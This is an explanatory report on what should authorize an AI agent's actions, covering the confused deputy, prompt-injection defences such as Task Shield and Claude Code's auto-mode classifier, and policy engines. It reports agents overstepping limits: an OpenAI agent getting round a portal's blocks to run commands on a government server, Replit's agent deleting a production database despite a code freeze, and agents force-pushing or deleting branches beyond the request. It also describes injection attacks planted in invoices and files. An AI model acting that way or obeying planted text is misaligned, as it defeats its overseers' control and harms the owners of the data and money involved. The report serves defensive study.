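# What should authorize an AI agent's proposed action: the user's request, policy, verified state or an independent approver

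## Why a proposed action needs authority from outside the model

An AI agent is software in which a language model uses tools to work on a task. It can read files and email, search websites, send messages, change records and, if its owner has connected it to a bank, move money. In computer security, authorization means granting a person or program permission to take such actions. A model's own output cannot authorize an action the model proposes, so this report examines what can.

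Suppose a clerk tells an agent, "Pay Northwind Printing's October invoice." The agent searches the clerk's mailbox and finds an emailed invoice for €4,800, payable to an account ending 7731. The model then proposes a transfer of €4,800 to that account. The proposal is plausible: the payee, amount and account number are all in the right format and match the invoice. But the company's supplier register lists a different account for Northwind, ending 2046. Northwind may have changed banks, or somebody may have forged the email to collect the money. The proposed transfer would look the same in either case. Company policy requires a second approver only when a clerk pays a registered supplier more than €5,000, so nobody else would have to review this payment.

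The transfer is at this stage a candidate action, i.e. one fully specified operation that the model proposes and that has not yet run.

### How model output becomes an action

A language model only produces text. Developers give it tools by describing each one and specifying a format for calling it, usually the tool's name followed by a value for each parameter. A surrounding program scans the output for text in that format, extracts the values and makes the call with real credentials. For a bank transfer, these might be an access key that the bank issued to the company. The bank therefore receives a properly authenticated instruction from a customer, and cannot tell from it whether a clerk typed the account number or a model copied it from an email.

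*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this situation from a jailbreak, which has a fairly direct target because the attacker is coaxing a chatbot into writing text it should refuse to write. With agents, the harmful step is often an ordinary operation, such as reading a file or sending a message, that many legitimate tasks also need. A filter for forbidden content would not stop a €4,800 payment to a printer, because the payment contains no such content.

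### Why the output cannot vouch for itself

Suppose the model justifies its proposal by correctly stating that the account matches the invoice and the amount is within the clerk's limit. These statements add no independent support, because the model generated them from the same material as the proposal, and whatever distorted the proposal can distort the justification too.

One source of distortion is indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content the agent reads while working for someone else. The attacker writes a webpage, document or email and waits for an agent to open it. The attack is possible because the user's instructions and the material the agent looks up both reach the model as text, so Qin and colleagues do not assume that a model can reliably tell instructions from data. The planted text doesn't have to look like a command. It can pass for a setup step,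 an audit requirement or a change of account details, and in the Northwind case a line announcing new bank details would be enough. Qin and colleagues ran agents without any defence on AgentTrap, a benchmark with 91 attacks hidden in places such as add-on instructions and helper files. About a fifth of the attacks succeeded with one Anthropic model and more than a third with another. The benchmark mixes many kinds of attack, so these are not rates for forged invoices, but they show that the problem is practical.

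Untrusted content here means text or data the agent reads that an outsider could have written or influenced. Northwind's invoice is untrusted content because an outsider could have written it, even if Northwind did send it and every figure on it is right.

The model can make mistakes even without an attacker. It might use the September invoice by mistake, read 4,800 as 8,400, or confuse Northwind Printing with a supplier of a similar name. A wrong value has the same format as a correct one, and the output may contain no sign of the error.

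An agent can also be overeager, pursuing a task past the limits set by its user or somebody else. An OpenAI agent did this on an Australian government website in June 2026. The company had assigned it to find public information on medicine spending as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence using emails and text messages tabled in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found that the server would run commands submitted through the portal's public interface without a login. It read portions of internal program files and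 settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The portal had blocked the agent before this. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who said that blocks were coming back and that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". None of these accounts mentions an outside attacker or a planted instruction. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "our models took actions we did not intend".

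The accounts come from ministers and from the company under investigation, and they describe what the agent did without explaining what in its training or instructions led to it. The agent was also an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so the case doesn't show how often released products behave this way. It does show that an innocent request is not enough to keep an agent's actions within bounds, even with no reported attacker. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of a very large number of runs, and the company wrote to the responsible agency on 10 September. Because such a review takes place after the runs, it can find an unauthorized action but can't prevent it.

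Outside authority would still be needed if better models made fewer such mistakes, as they may well do. A model that read the Northwind invoice perfectly would still arrive at account 7731, because that is the account on the invoice. Being right also doesn't entitle a model to decide. A company that wants a second approver above €5,000 wants one even for its most careful accountant.

### The confused deputy

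A version of this problem arose in computer security long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers using a compiler there could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX, the system directory that held the statistics file. The billing records were in SYSX too. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

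Hardy considers several obvious fixes and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want a file there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and the compiler would need changing whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until the company added the licence. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the customer's and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call to switch between the two, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to perform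 stated operations on it.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026), a paper on how authority should pass along chains of programs and AI agents, formally defines this failure, known as the confused deputy. A privilege is a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation on a resource. A confused deputy occurs when a user *U* lacks the privilege, a deputy *D* holds it, *U* sends *D* a request, and *D* performs *o* on *r* as a consequence. This can happen without malice, because the definition requires only that *D* use its own authority to carry out a request from a user who lacks that authority.

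If the Northwind email is a forgery, its writer is *U*. He cannot pay money out of the company's account, but the agent can, and it would do so because of what he wrote. Only the condition about sending a request fits loosely, because Tymshare's compiler took the file name from a customer who had at least some legitimate reason to give it orders, while the agent takes the account number from a stranger whose text it came across while serving the clerk. Gallo also shows that the failure remains possible wherever a system checks only that a program holds a suitable permission, and not whether that permission belongs to the request that caused the action. A bank that accepts any correctly authenticated instruction makes only the first check.

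In the Medicare incident, by contrast, the agent had no account on the portal and so no privileges to misuse. It obtained access that nobody had given it. A safeguard that monitors only the credentials a company gives its agent would miss this kind of conduct, which began with ordinary web requests.

### Checking every action before it takes effect

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard at the door. Its principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. To do this, the system must have a foolproof way of identifying where each request comes from. Reusing the result of an earlier check to save time is suspect, because the system must update the stored result when the authority changes. An agent that paid Northwind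 without trouble in September therefore still needs its authority checked before it pays again in October.

Least privilege requires every program and user to operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. For example, an agent that pays invoices should not be able to edit the supplier register. This does not settle the Northwind question, because paying the account ending 7731 and paying the one ending 2046 require the same privilege. Qin and colleagues respond by applying the principle at the moment of action, checking whether the current task and policy cover the specific operation on the specific target.

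In a conventional system, such checking is done by a reference monitor, a concept from the early 1970s. It stands between programs and the resources they use. Programs must be unable to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. Saltzer and Schroeder explain the need for smallness under the principle of economy of mechanism. Normal use does not reveal an unwanted access path, so somebody has to inspect the mechanism, line by line if necessary. A language model is poorly suited to this job because nobody can verify it by reading it, and because its input may include text written by an attacker.

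For an agent, the corresponding component is a gate outside the model that every candidate action must pass before it takes effect. Covering every action is the hard part. The Medicare portal refused the agent at the usual entry point, but the agent got in by another route.

### Authority confusion

The Northwind invoice is an unsuitable basis for a gate's decision. Qin and colleagues, whose AIRGuard is a gate of this kind, coined the term authority confusion for an agent's mistake of treating attacker-influenced content as sufficient justification for an action with effects outside the conversation. They argue that content may inform a decision but not authorize it. Documentation that describes an outside web address as an "audit" endpoint does not permit the agent to send company reports there, and a downloaded script's usefulness for a task does not permit the agent to run it.

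They express the mistake as a slide between two relations. Let *a* be the proposed action, *H* everything the agent has observed so far, and *g* the user's task together with the protected policy. The agent confuses Suggested(*a* | *H*), which means that something it has read points towards the action, with Justified(*a* | *g*, *H*), which means that the task and policy support the action in the light of what it has read. The rule they want a gate to enforce is

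Execute(*a*) ⇒ Justified(*a* | *g*, *H*).

A correct parameter is therefore weak evidence that an action is authorized. The account ending 7731 may exist, and the model may have copied its number correctly, but still nobody has authorized a payment to it. A convincing tone is no better as evidence, since requests that mention compliance or routine account changes are easy to write. Content still has a role in justification, however, because *H* appears on both sides of the distinction. It is needed here because the clerk never mentioned an amount, and the figure of €4,800 came from the invoice.

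The definition is narrower than the rule because it covers only cases where an attacker has influenced the content. Nobody has reported that in the Medicare case, but the agent's conduct would still break the rule, because a request for public statistics does not justify running instructions on somebody else's server.

### Four questions about an action

"Is this action authorized?" combines several questions that have different answers and need different evidence. Each has its own source of authority, meaning something outside the model's output that can make a proposed action permissible.

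| Question | Source of authority | In the Northwind example |
|---|---|---|
| Was the action asked for? | The user's request | The clerk named a supplier and a month, but no amount and no account |
| Is it allowed? | Policy: rules fixed in advance by the system's owner about who may do what, to which resource, under which conditions | A clerk may pay registered suppliers up to €5,000 |
| Are its factual premises true? | Verified state: facts that trusted code reads from a system of record, not from the model's or the user's account of them | The register holds an account ending 2046 |
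| Has someone entitled to do so agreed? | An independent approver: a person or institution, other than the agent and the requester's own session, that is entitled to permit or refuse the action | Nobody has, and policy demands nobody at this amount |

The answers can differ in almost any combination. Tymshare's customer asked for debugging output in the billing file but had no right to put it there. A manager can approve a payment in good faith even though the account number on it is false. If an agent went on to pay Northwind's November invoice, using the right account and staying well within the limit, the payment might satisfy the policy and match the register even though the clerk had not asked for it.

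## The user's request as the source of authority

If the agent paid Northwind's November invoice unprompted, the payment could be wrong solely because the clerk had not asked for it. This is the basic reason to treat the user's request as a source of authority. The agent works for the clerk, and company policy permits any payment of up to €5,000 to a registered supplier, so only the clerk's request identifies which payment is wanted now.

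The request also reaches the agent by a safer route than the invoice does, because the clerk types it directly into the session, where someone who can only send email to the company cannot alter it. With the request, the agent can also judge whether an operation suits the task. A list of forbidden operations cannot provide for this, since deleting a folder may be the whole job in one task and a disaster in another.

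Checks that don't take the user's request into account tend to block legitimate work. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 test runs in which its checks raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorized the recipient, but only in ordinary prose, and the check used a list of allowed recipients that didn't reflect what the user had written.

A gate has to read the request in the user's own words, not in the notes about it that agents often keep as a memory on long tasks. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes an experiment on memories that wrongly recorded a permission. An unauthorized action followed in 99.0% of trials with the false memory, and in 1 of 390 trials when the memory was corrected and nothing else changed. Repeating a lapsed permission made such false records more common. They appeared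 in 0.5% of memories when no later message restated the permission, and in 17.5% when two messages did.

The hard part is comparing the user's request with the proposed action. Task Shield, Chrome and Claude Code all use a second language model for this, and they differ mainly in what input that model receives.

### Task Shield

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed that a defence should stop asking whether an instruction is harmful and ask whether it serves the user's task. Their system works through each message in the conversation. A language model extracts every instruction it can find, including implicit and nested ones. Those in the user's messages form a set of user tasks, *T*. For every other instruction *e*, whether it comes from the agent's plans, its tool calls or the text that a tool returns, the model then scores from 0 to 1 how far *e* contributes to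 each task *t* in the set. The system adds up the scores:

C(*e*) = Σ c(*e*, *t*), summed over all *t* in *T*.

If the total is zero, or no higher than a small threshold, the system treats the instruction as misaligned. It stops a misaligned tool call and reminds the agent what the user asked for, so the agent can try again. Jia and colleagues chose a graded score over a yes-or-no answer because many useful steps are indirect. For example, an agent can hardly book a meeting room without first looking up which rooms are free.

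Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant handling travel, office documents, banking and workplace chat while an attacker plants instructions in what the assistant reads. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and the strongest of three attacks, Task Shield reduced the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's intended action, from 47.69% to 2.07%. The agent also completed more of its users' tasks than it had without the defence. In banking, the attack success rate fell from 62.50% to 6.25%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Jia and colleagues ran each task once. They also acknowledge that the shield is susceptible to attackers who adapt to it.

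That susceptibility comes partly from Task Shield's design. It examines tool outputs, so text that misleads the agent also reaches the model checking the agent. Requiring only that an action contribute to the user's task is also a weak test. Jia and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails Bob when the user asked it to email Alice. The test should catch this because the user named Alice, but when the user names nobody, an email to almost anyone could contribute to the task.

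### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google addressed the first of these problems by keeping web content away from the checking model. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a planning model that reads webpages and proposes actions, and a separate User Alignment Critic that approves or vetoes each one. The critic receives only metadata about the action and checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and can propose something else. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user. A variant of the critic also checks whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent opens it. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same metadata-only design.

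The omission means that a malicious page cannot influence the critic directly. It can still do so indirectly, because the planner has read the page and its proposal may include values from it, such as a forged account number, which the critic then receives as metadata.

Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that its job, approving or rejecting one action, is also simpler. That is plausible when an agent asked to buy a T-shirt tries to open a bank's website, but less so when the right decision depends on something written on the page. Neither Google post gives error rates for the critic, so nobody outside the company can tell how often it rejects good actions or approves bad ones. Chrome also requires a person's approval before steps such as payments.

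### What Claude Code's classifier receives

Anthropic has published much more about the equivalent check in Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of those decisions instead. The classifier is another language model, given written criteria. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier does not check read-only tools or edits to files inside the project, which users can review and reverse through version control. It checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

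The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user implicitly approved something earlier. This also removes the agent's true explanations.

It also strips out whatever the tools returned, which is where planted instructions usually are. Suppose an agent tries to send the project's passwords to a web address because a file told it to do so "for validation". The classifier doesn't need to see the file, because nothing in the user's messages asks for passwords to be sent anywhere. But without the tool results, the classifier lacks provenance, the record of which sources influenced a value. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found it in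 a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss in exchange for resistance to injection.

The company also tried adding the agent's prose and the tool results, which made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and leaves more room for the agent's framing. When the company removed the user's messages and left only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This is good evidence for the request as a source of authority, because without it the classifier became stricter and could no longer recognize permission.

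How the classifier interprets the user's messages matters as much as whether it has them. Anthropic instructs it that the prompt establishes what is authorized, and that anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order to fix it. Agents do not reliably observe that distinction. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a simulated user continue 100 real coding sessions with only "how" and "why" questions. All three models they tested sometimes went beyond answering, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest model.

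When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so everything the second agent does looks authorized. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the work is delegated, while it can still compare the instruction with the real user's words.

### Vague requests and drastic actions

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

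| Test set | Number of actions | Result measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Benign calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send private data out (exfiltration) | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the closest to real misconduct and also the least precise. It represents about nine of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so it omits overeager actions that nobody noticed.

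In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one user told the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed code changes awaiting review. The user didn't mention a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the shared server. But a force-push can be part of cleaning up a pull request, and the classifier treated the request as approval.

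In an earlier incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository, and they can exist both on a programmer's own machine and on a server that colleagues use. The agent listed the branches on the server and deleted those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic says auto mode should block such an action because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. A test of relevance would allow it, since deleting old branches is obviously relevant to cleaning them up. The gate also has to check whether the user consented to this much destruction, and the request contains very little evidence about that. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

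Vague requests are common enough in practice to matter. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such requests with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 maintenance tasks based on documented incidents and known tool behaviour. Each task has 32 versions, which vary how clearly the user states the action, how precisely the user identifies the target, and whether a mistake would affect shared systems. Across five combinations of agent and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted crossed at least one boundary, either by changing the wrong object or by doing more than the task needed. Phrases that could fit several objects, such as "the old one", were the main cause of wrong targets. Agents were almost as ready to act when the wording placed the task on a shared production system. The agents ran without any confirmation step, so these figures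 describe the proposals a gate would have to handle, not how well a gate would perform.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode with the same kind of request, using 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent or the risk was not. The prompts led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that it should have stopped, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files and never reached the classifier. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions that the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

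The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload, which seems right because they deliberately made every prompt ambiguous. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Even so, errors on that scale in both directions suggest that the classifier had little information to base its decisions on. When the request does not specify how far an action should extend, a stricter classifier blocks more legitimate work and a more lenient one allows more damage.

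### Clear requests with hidden effects

Even a clear request can also be a poor guide if the gate has no information about what the action will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`, whose effect depends on instructions in a project file called a Makefile. The command deletes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. Because the request and the command are the same in both projects, a check that compares only those two must give the same verdict.

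Wu and colleagues tested several approval systems on SABER, a benchmark of 682 shell tasks in which naively carrying out a legitimate request causes harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without any approval step and in 14.8% with auto mode. This difference only roughly measures what the classifier adds, because the two runs used different surrounding software. The experimenters also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a GLM model as the agent, so the result does not describe the product as Anthropic ships it. In a second benchmark, the user asks the agent to run a tool that contains a hidden step deleting or overwriting a file. With auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. In one case the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, and auto mode allowed the agent to run exactly that command, which deleted three database tables.

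Wu and colleagues' system, CAPER, runs each command in an isolated container, records what changes, and gives a model a short report of the effects along with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, CAPER restores the earlier state. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with CAPER, using the same models, the share of SABER tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The drop was much larger on the benchmark of hidden effects, where harm had occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks and now occurred in 6.9%. Each dangerous task in the hidden-effects benchmark has a harmless twin with an identical request and command. In a separate comparison, an approver that read the full conversation without the effects report blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, while CAPER blocked 1.0%.

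The request is still the standard here, but the gate compares it with observed effects instead of the text of a command. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited because restoring a container does not undo anything that has left it. An agent can test a database migration on a copy, for example, but not a bank transfer, because restoring the container would not return the money.

Anthropic has moved some way in the same direction. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that might discard unsaved work. The software also checks whether code is going to a public or private destination. These changes followed a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on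 those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately hostile, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

### Tests against planted instructions

Prompt injection, like overeager actions, tests a request-based check. Anthropic commissioned an evaluation from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

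This is weak evidence of what the check contributes, because the attacks rarely succeeded without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which is too few to measure the check's effect. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, which may have made them less effective against newer ones. Auto mode also includes a separate scanner that looks for planted instructions in tool results and warns the agent about them, so even a larger difference would not have isolated the effect of comparing actions with the request. Anthropic advises treating the results as a measurement of the underlying model.

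The same evaluation included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on. This comparison is more informative about automatic review in general, because many attacks succeeded without the reviewer. However, it concerns another company's reviewer, and OpenAI has since released a new version.

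Testing a fixed set of attacks also cannot show what happens when an attacker looks for a new one. In August 2026, a security researcher reported an attack outside the Trajectory Labs set that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

### Whether anyone can verify intent

All these checks estimate what the user meant, and Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that no check can do more. They distinguish whether an action follows the rules, for example by staying within a budget, from whether it does what the user wanted. A program can answer the first question with a yes or no and confirm the answer later from the agent's spending. Nobody can confirm the second in the same way, because the fact that would settle it is in the user's mind. A system can collect feedback, but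 people judge a decision partly by how it turned out, and a user who accepts a result may merely be putting up with it.

Some researchers reach a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide non-trivial facts about how arbitrary programs behave. Bhatia and Neuman instead start from the premise that intent has no formal definition, so there is no ground truth to check it against. They therefore object to the word "verified". One of their targets is Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. It uses cryptography to bind an agent's purchase to an amount, a merchant and a period that the user approved. They consider the engineering sound but think the name will lead people to believe that the standard also establishes what the user meant.

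A gate that relies on an estimate of intent needs a cutoff for allowing actions. To choose one, a developer would want to know how often actions scoring above, say, 0.8 were what users wanted. If Bhatia and Neuman are right, that information does not exist, and the developer ends up tuning the cutoff to complaints and acceptance rates. They call this the calibration paradox. Setting the cutoff very high doesn't avoid it, because the system then keeps stopping to ask, and users learn to approve without reading. They recommend reporting conformity to rules as a pass or fail and intent as an openly uncertain estimate, and requiring more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. They list calibration among the problems they don't know how to solve.

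The best reply is that a gate only has to check what the user authorized, not what the user wanted, and people authorize things by communicating them. A clerk who privately hopes that the agent will pay November's invoice too has not authorized the payment. Anthropic's rule that only the prompt establishes authority reflects this view, and so in effect does Lim and Neo's definition of overeagerness as going beyond what a reasonable user would expect. Several people can apply a standard like that to the same request and compare their answers, and developers can build tests on it. For each task in UnderSpecBench, Ji and colleagues listed the objects the agent should change and those it had to leave alone, and a program then compared the system's state before and after. User feedback does not always depend on outcomes, either. Some of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were in the test set because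 an employee had refused them before they ran.

This answers the claim that there is nothing to calibrate against, but calibration is still difficult. A measured error rate depends on the cases used to measure it: Anthropic's figure was 17%, while the rate for deliberately ambiguous requests was 70.3%. A cutoff that suits one company's programmers could be badly wrong for another's accounts department. Reasonable readers also disagree about borderline cases. In one of the false alarms in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, a user had named a website and the agent posted to a page within it, which was authorized only if the permission covered the whole site. Bhatia and Neuman are right that "verified" is the wrong word for this kind of judgment, but developers can still test and improve it.

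### What the clerk's request settles

The request "Pay Northwind Printing's October invoice" calls for one payment to one supplier for one invoice. A gate that compares the agent's proposed actions with this request can stop a transfer to a different supplier, a second payment of the same bill, or an email that sends the supplier register to a stranger. This comparison works best against injected instructions that lead the agent away from its task.

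The clerk's request did not name an account, so it fits a transfer to the account ending 7731 as well as one to the account ending 2046. Task Shield would probably pass either transfer, because each appears to contribute to paying the invoice. A model that received only the payee, the amount and the account number would have nothing to compare the number with. Auto mode's criteria are stricter about details that the agent supplies. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant a different job. By the same reasoning, the request authorizes neither account, so a gate that applied the rule strictly would block both the fraudulent payment and the correct one.

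The clerk did not mention €4,800, but somebody who asks an agent to pay an invoice normally means the sum on it. That is a fair reading of the request, though it becomes less safe the further the sum is from what the clerk expected. It is harder to read the request as covering the account number too, because the number's appearance on the invoice does not authorize a payment to that account.

The clerk could type the account number into the request, and the gate could then compare the digits exactly, without estimating intent. But if the clerk had copied 7731 from the email, the agent would have a clear and sincere request to pay the wrong account. Typing the number also wouldn't entitle the clerk to order a payment that company policy forbids.

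## Policy as the source of authority

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a salary database to show how a sincere request can exceed the authority of the person making it. An employee logs in to a company's agent and types "show me all employee salaries". The request is clear, the employee is authenticated, and answering requires a query to the personnel database. The employee has no right to see that database, but the agent can access it because it also performs administrative tasks.

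An agent that runs the query becomes a confused deputy, as Tymshare's compiler did. Siu and colleagues classify this as a failure of source authorization, but their formal test for source authorization checks only whether an instruction came from an authenticated source, and the employee's instruction did. The query is wrong because the employee lacks a permission, and the agent could not learn that from the employee's words.

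A gate therefore needs rules that the system's owner has fixed in advance. Their main advantage is that ordinary code can apply them. A persuasive email may influence a model that reads it, but 4,800 is less than 5,000 whatever the email says. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the decision as a function,

authorize(*T*, *P*, Π) → (*D*, *L*),

where *T* is the proposed tool call, *P* is a record of the agent's identity and limits, and Π is the set of rules. The result is a decision *D* to allow, deny or escalate, and a signed log entry *L*. No model takes part, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. If the rules are unavailable or the agent's identity has expired, the function denies the call. An auditor can later take a payment from the log, run the function again and find the rule that allowed it. A classifier like the one in Claude Code offers no such assurance, since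 a second run may produce a different verdict.

Policy also constrains the user. A check that only compares an agent's action with the user's request does not protect a company from an employee who is dishonest or merely curious about colleagues' pay.

### Instructions in a prompt

Writing a rule into the agent's prompt does not have this effect. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his public posts, the agent then deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

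Lemkin's instruction to freeze the code was a rule, but only the model could apply it. The surrounding software would still run a deletion during the freeze. Separating the databases protects live data without relying on the model, because an agent confined to a development copy cannot delete live data whatever it writes. A code freeze becomes an enforced policy only when software checks every proposed change against it and blocks violations.

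### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine is a program that takes a description of a proposed action, compares it with a set of rules and returns a decision. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, is a common choice for writing the rules. Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, uses a language called Rego.

As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, a Cedar rule refers to a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context (other facts about the situation). Each rule permits or forbids the action, and "when" and "unless" clauses can limit the rule. A schema lists the kinds of people, actions and objects in the application. Cedar's validator checks the rules against the schema, so it can catch a misspelt attribute before the rule is used.

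The invented company's payment policy might look like this in a Cedar-like form:

```
permit (
    principal in Role::"Clerk",
    action == Action::"PayInvoice",
    resource in SupplierRegister::"Active"
);

forbid (
    principal in Role::"Clerk",
    action == Action::"PayInvoice",
    resource
)
when { context.amountEUR > 5000 }
unless { context.secondApproval };
```

The policy engine denies the action if any "forbid" rule applies. Otherwise it allows the action if at least one "permit" rule applies. If no rule applies, it denies the action. This default denial covers operations that nobody considered when writing the rules. For example, the engine denies an agent's attempt to delete a supplier because no rule permits it, even though none forbids it.

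For the proposed Northwind payment, the principal is the clerk, the resource is Northwind Printing and the amount is €4,800. The first rule applies, the second does not, and the engine allows the payment. At €5,200, it would deny the payment until a second approver agreed.

The engine's decision depends on whom the gate enters as the principal. If the gate enters the agent in the salary example, the engine correctly reports that the agent may query the database, and the employee sees everyone's pay. The gate has to enter the employee instead, using the identity from the login session rather than anything the model has written.

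### The Command Gate

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose a stricter arrangement, in which the model never writes privileged tool calls at all. The owner defines a finite set of action types, and the model can only choose one and fill in its parameters. Formally, the system consists of

*F* = (*A*, *T*, *P*, σ),

where *A* is the set of action types, *T* specifies what kind of value each parameter takes, *P* is a set of policy conditions, and σ is a function that returns "allow" or "deny" for an action, its parameters and its context. The model proposes an action in this restricted vocabulary. A program called the Command Gate, which contains no language model, evaluates σ. If the answer is "allow", a trusted adapter translates the action into a real tool call.

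One example is a research assistant that can search, read and summarize documents, write to memory, send email and declassify information. A PDF contains hidden instructions to email the user's private login key to a stranger. The model may well propose the email, but the gate denies it because the key is labeled "confidential" and has not been declassified.

Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem. If σ is deterministic, uses no language model, covers every action and is correctly implemented, then no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action that is outside *A* or for which σ returns "deny".

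This follows almost immediately from the premises, since a gate that covers every action lets nothing run without permission. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that people have to get the parser, rules, labels and adapters right. A persuasive prompt cannot defeat the gate, but an action can bypass it through a route that people forgot to cover. Bhattarai and Vu call the result "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee about the LLM". The model may still suggest harmful actions, and someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful email.

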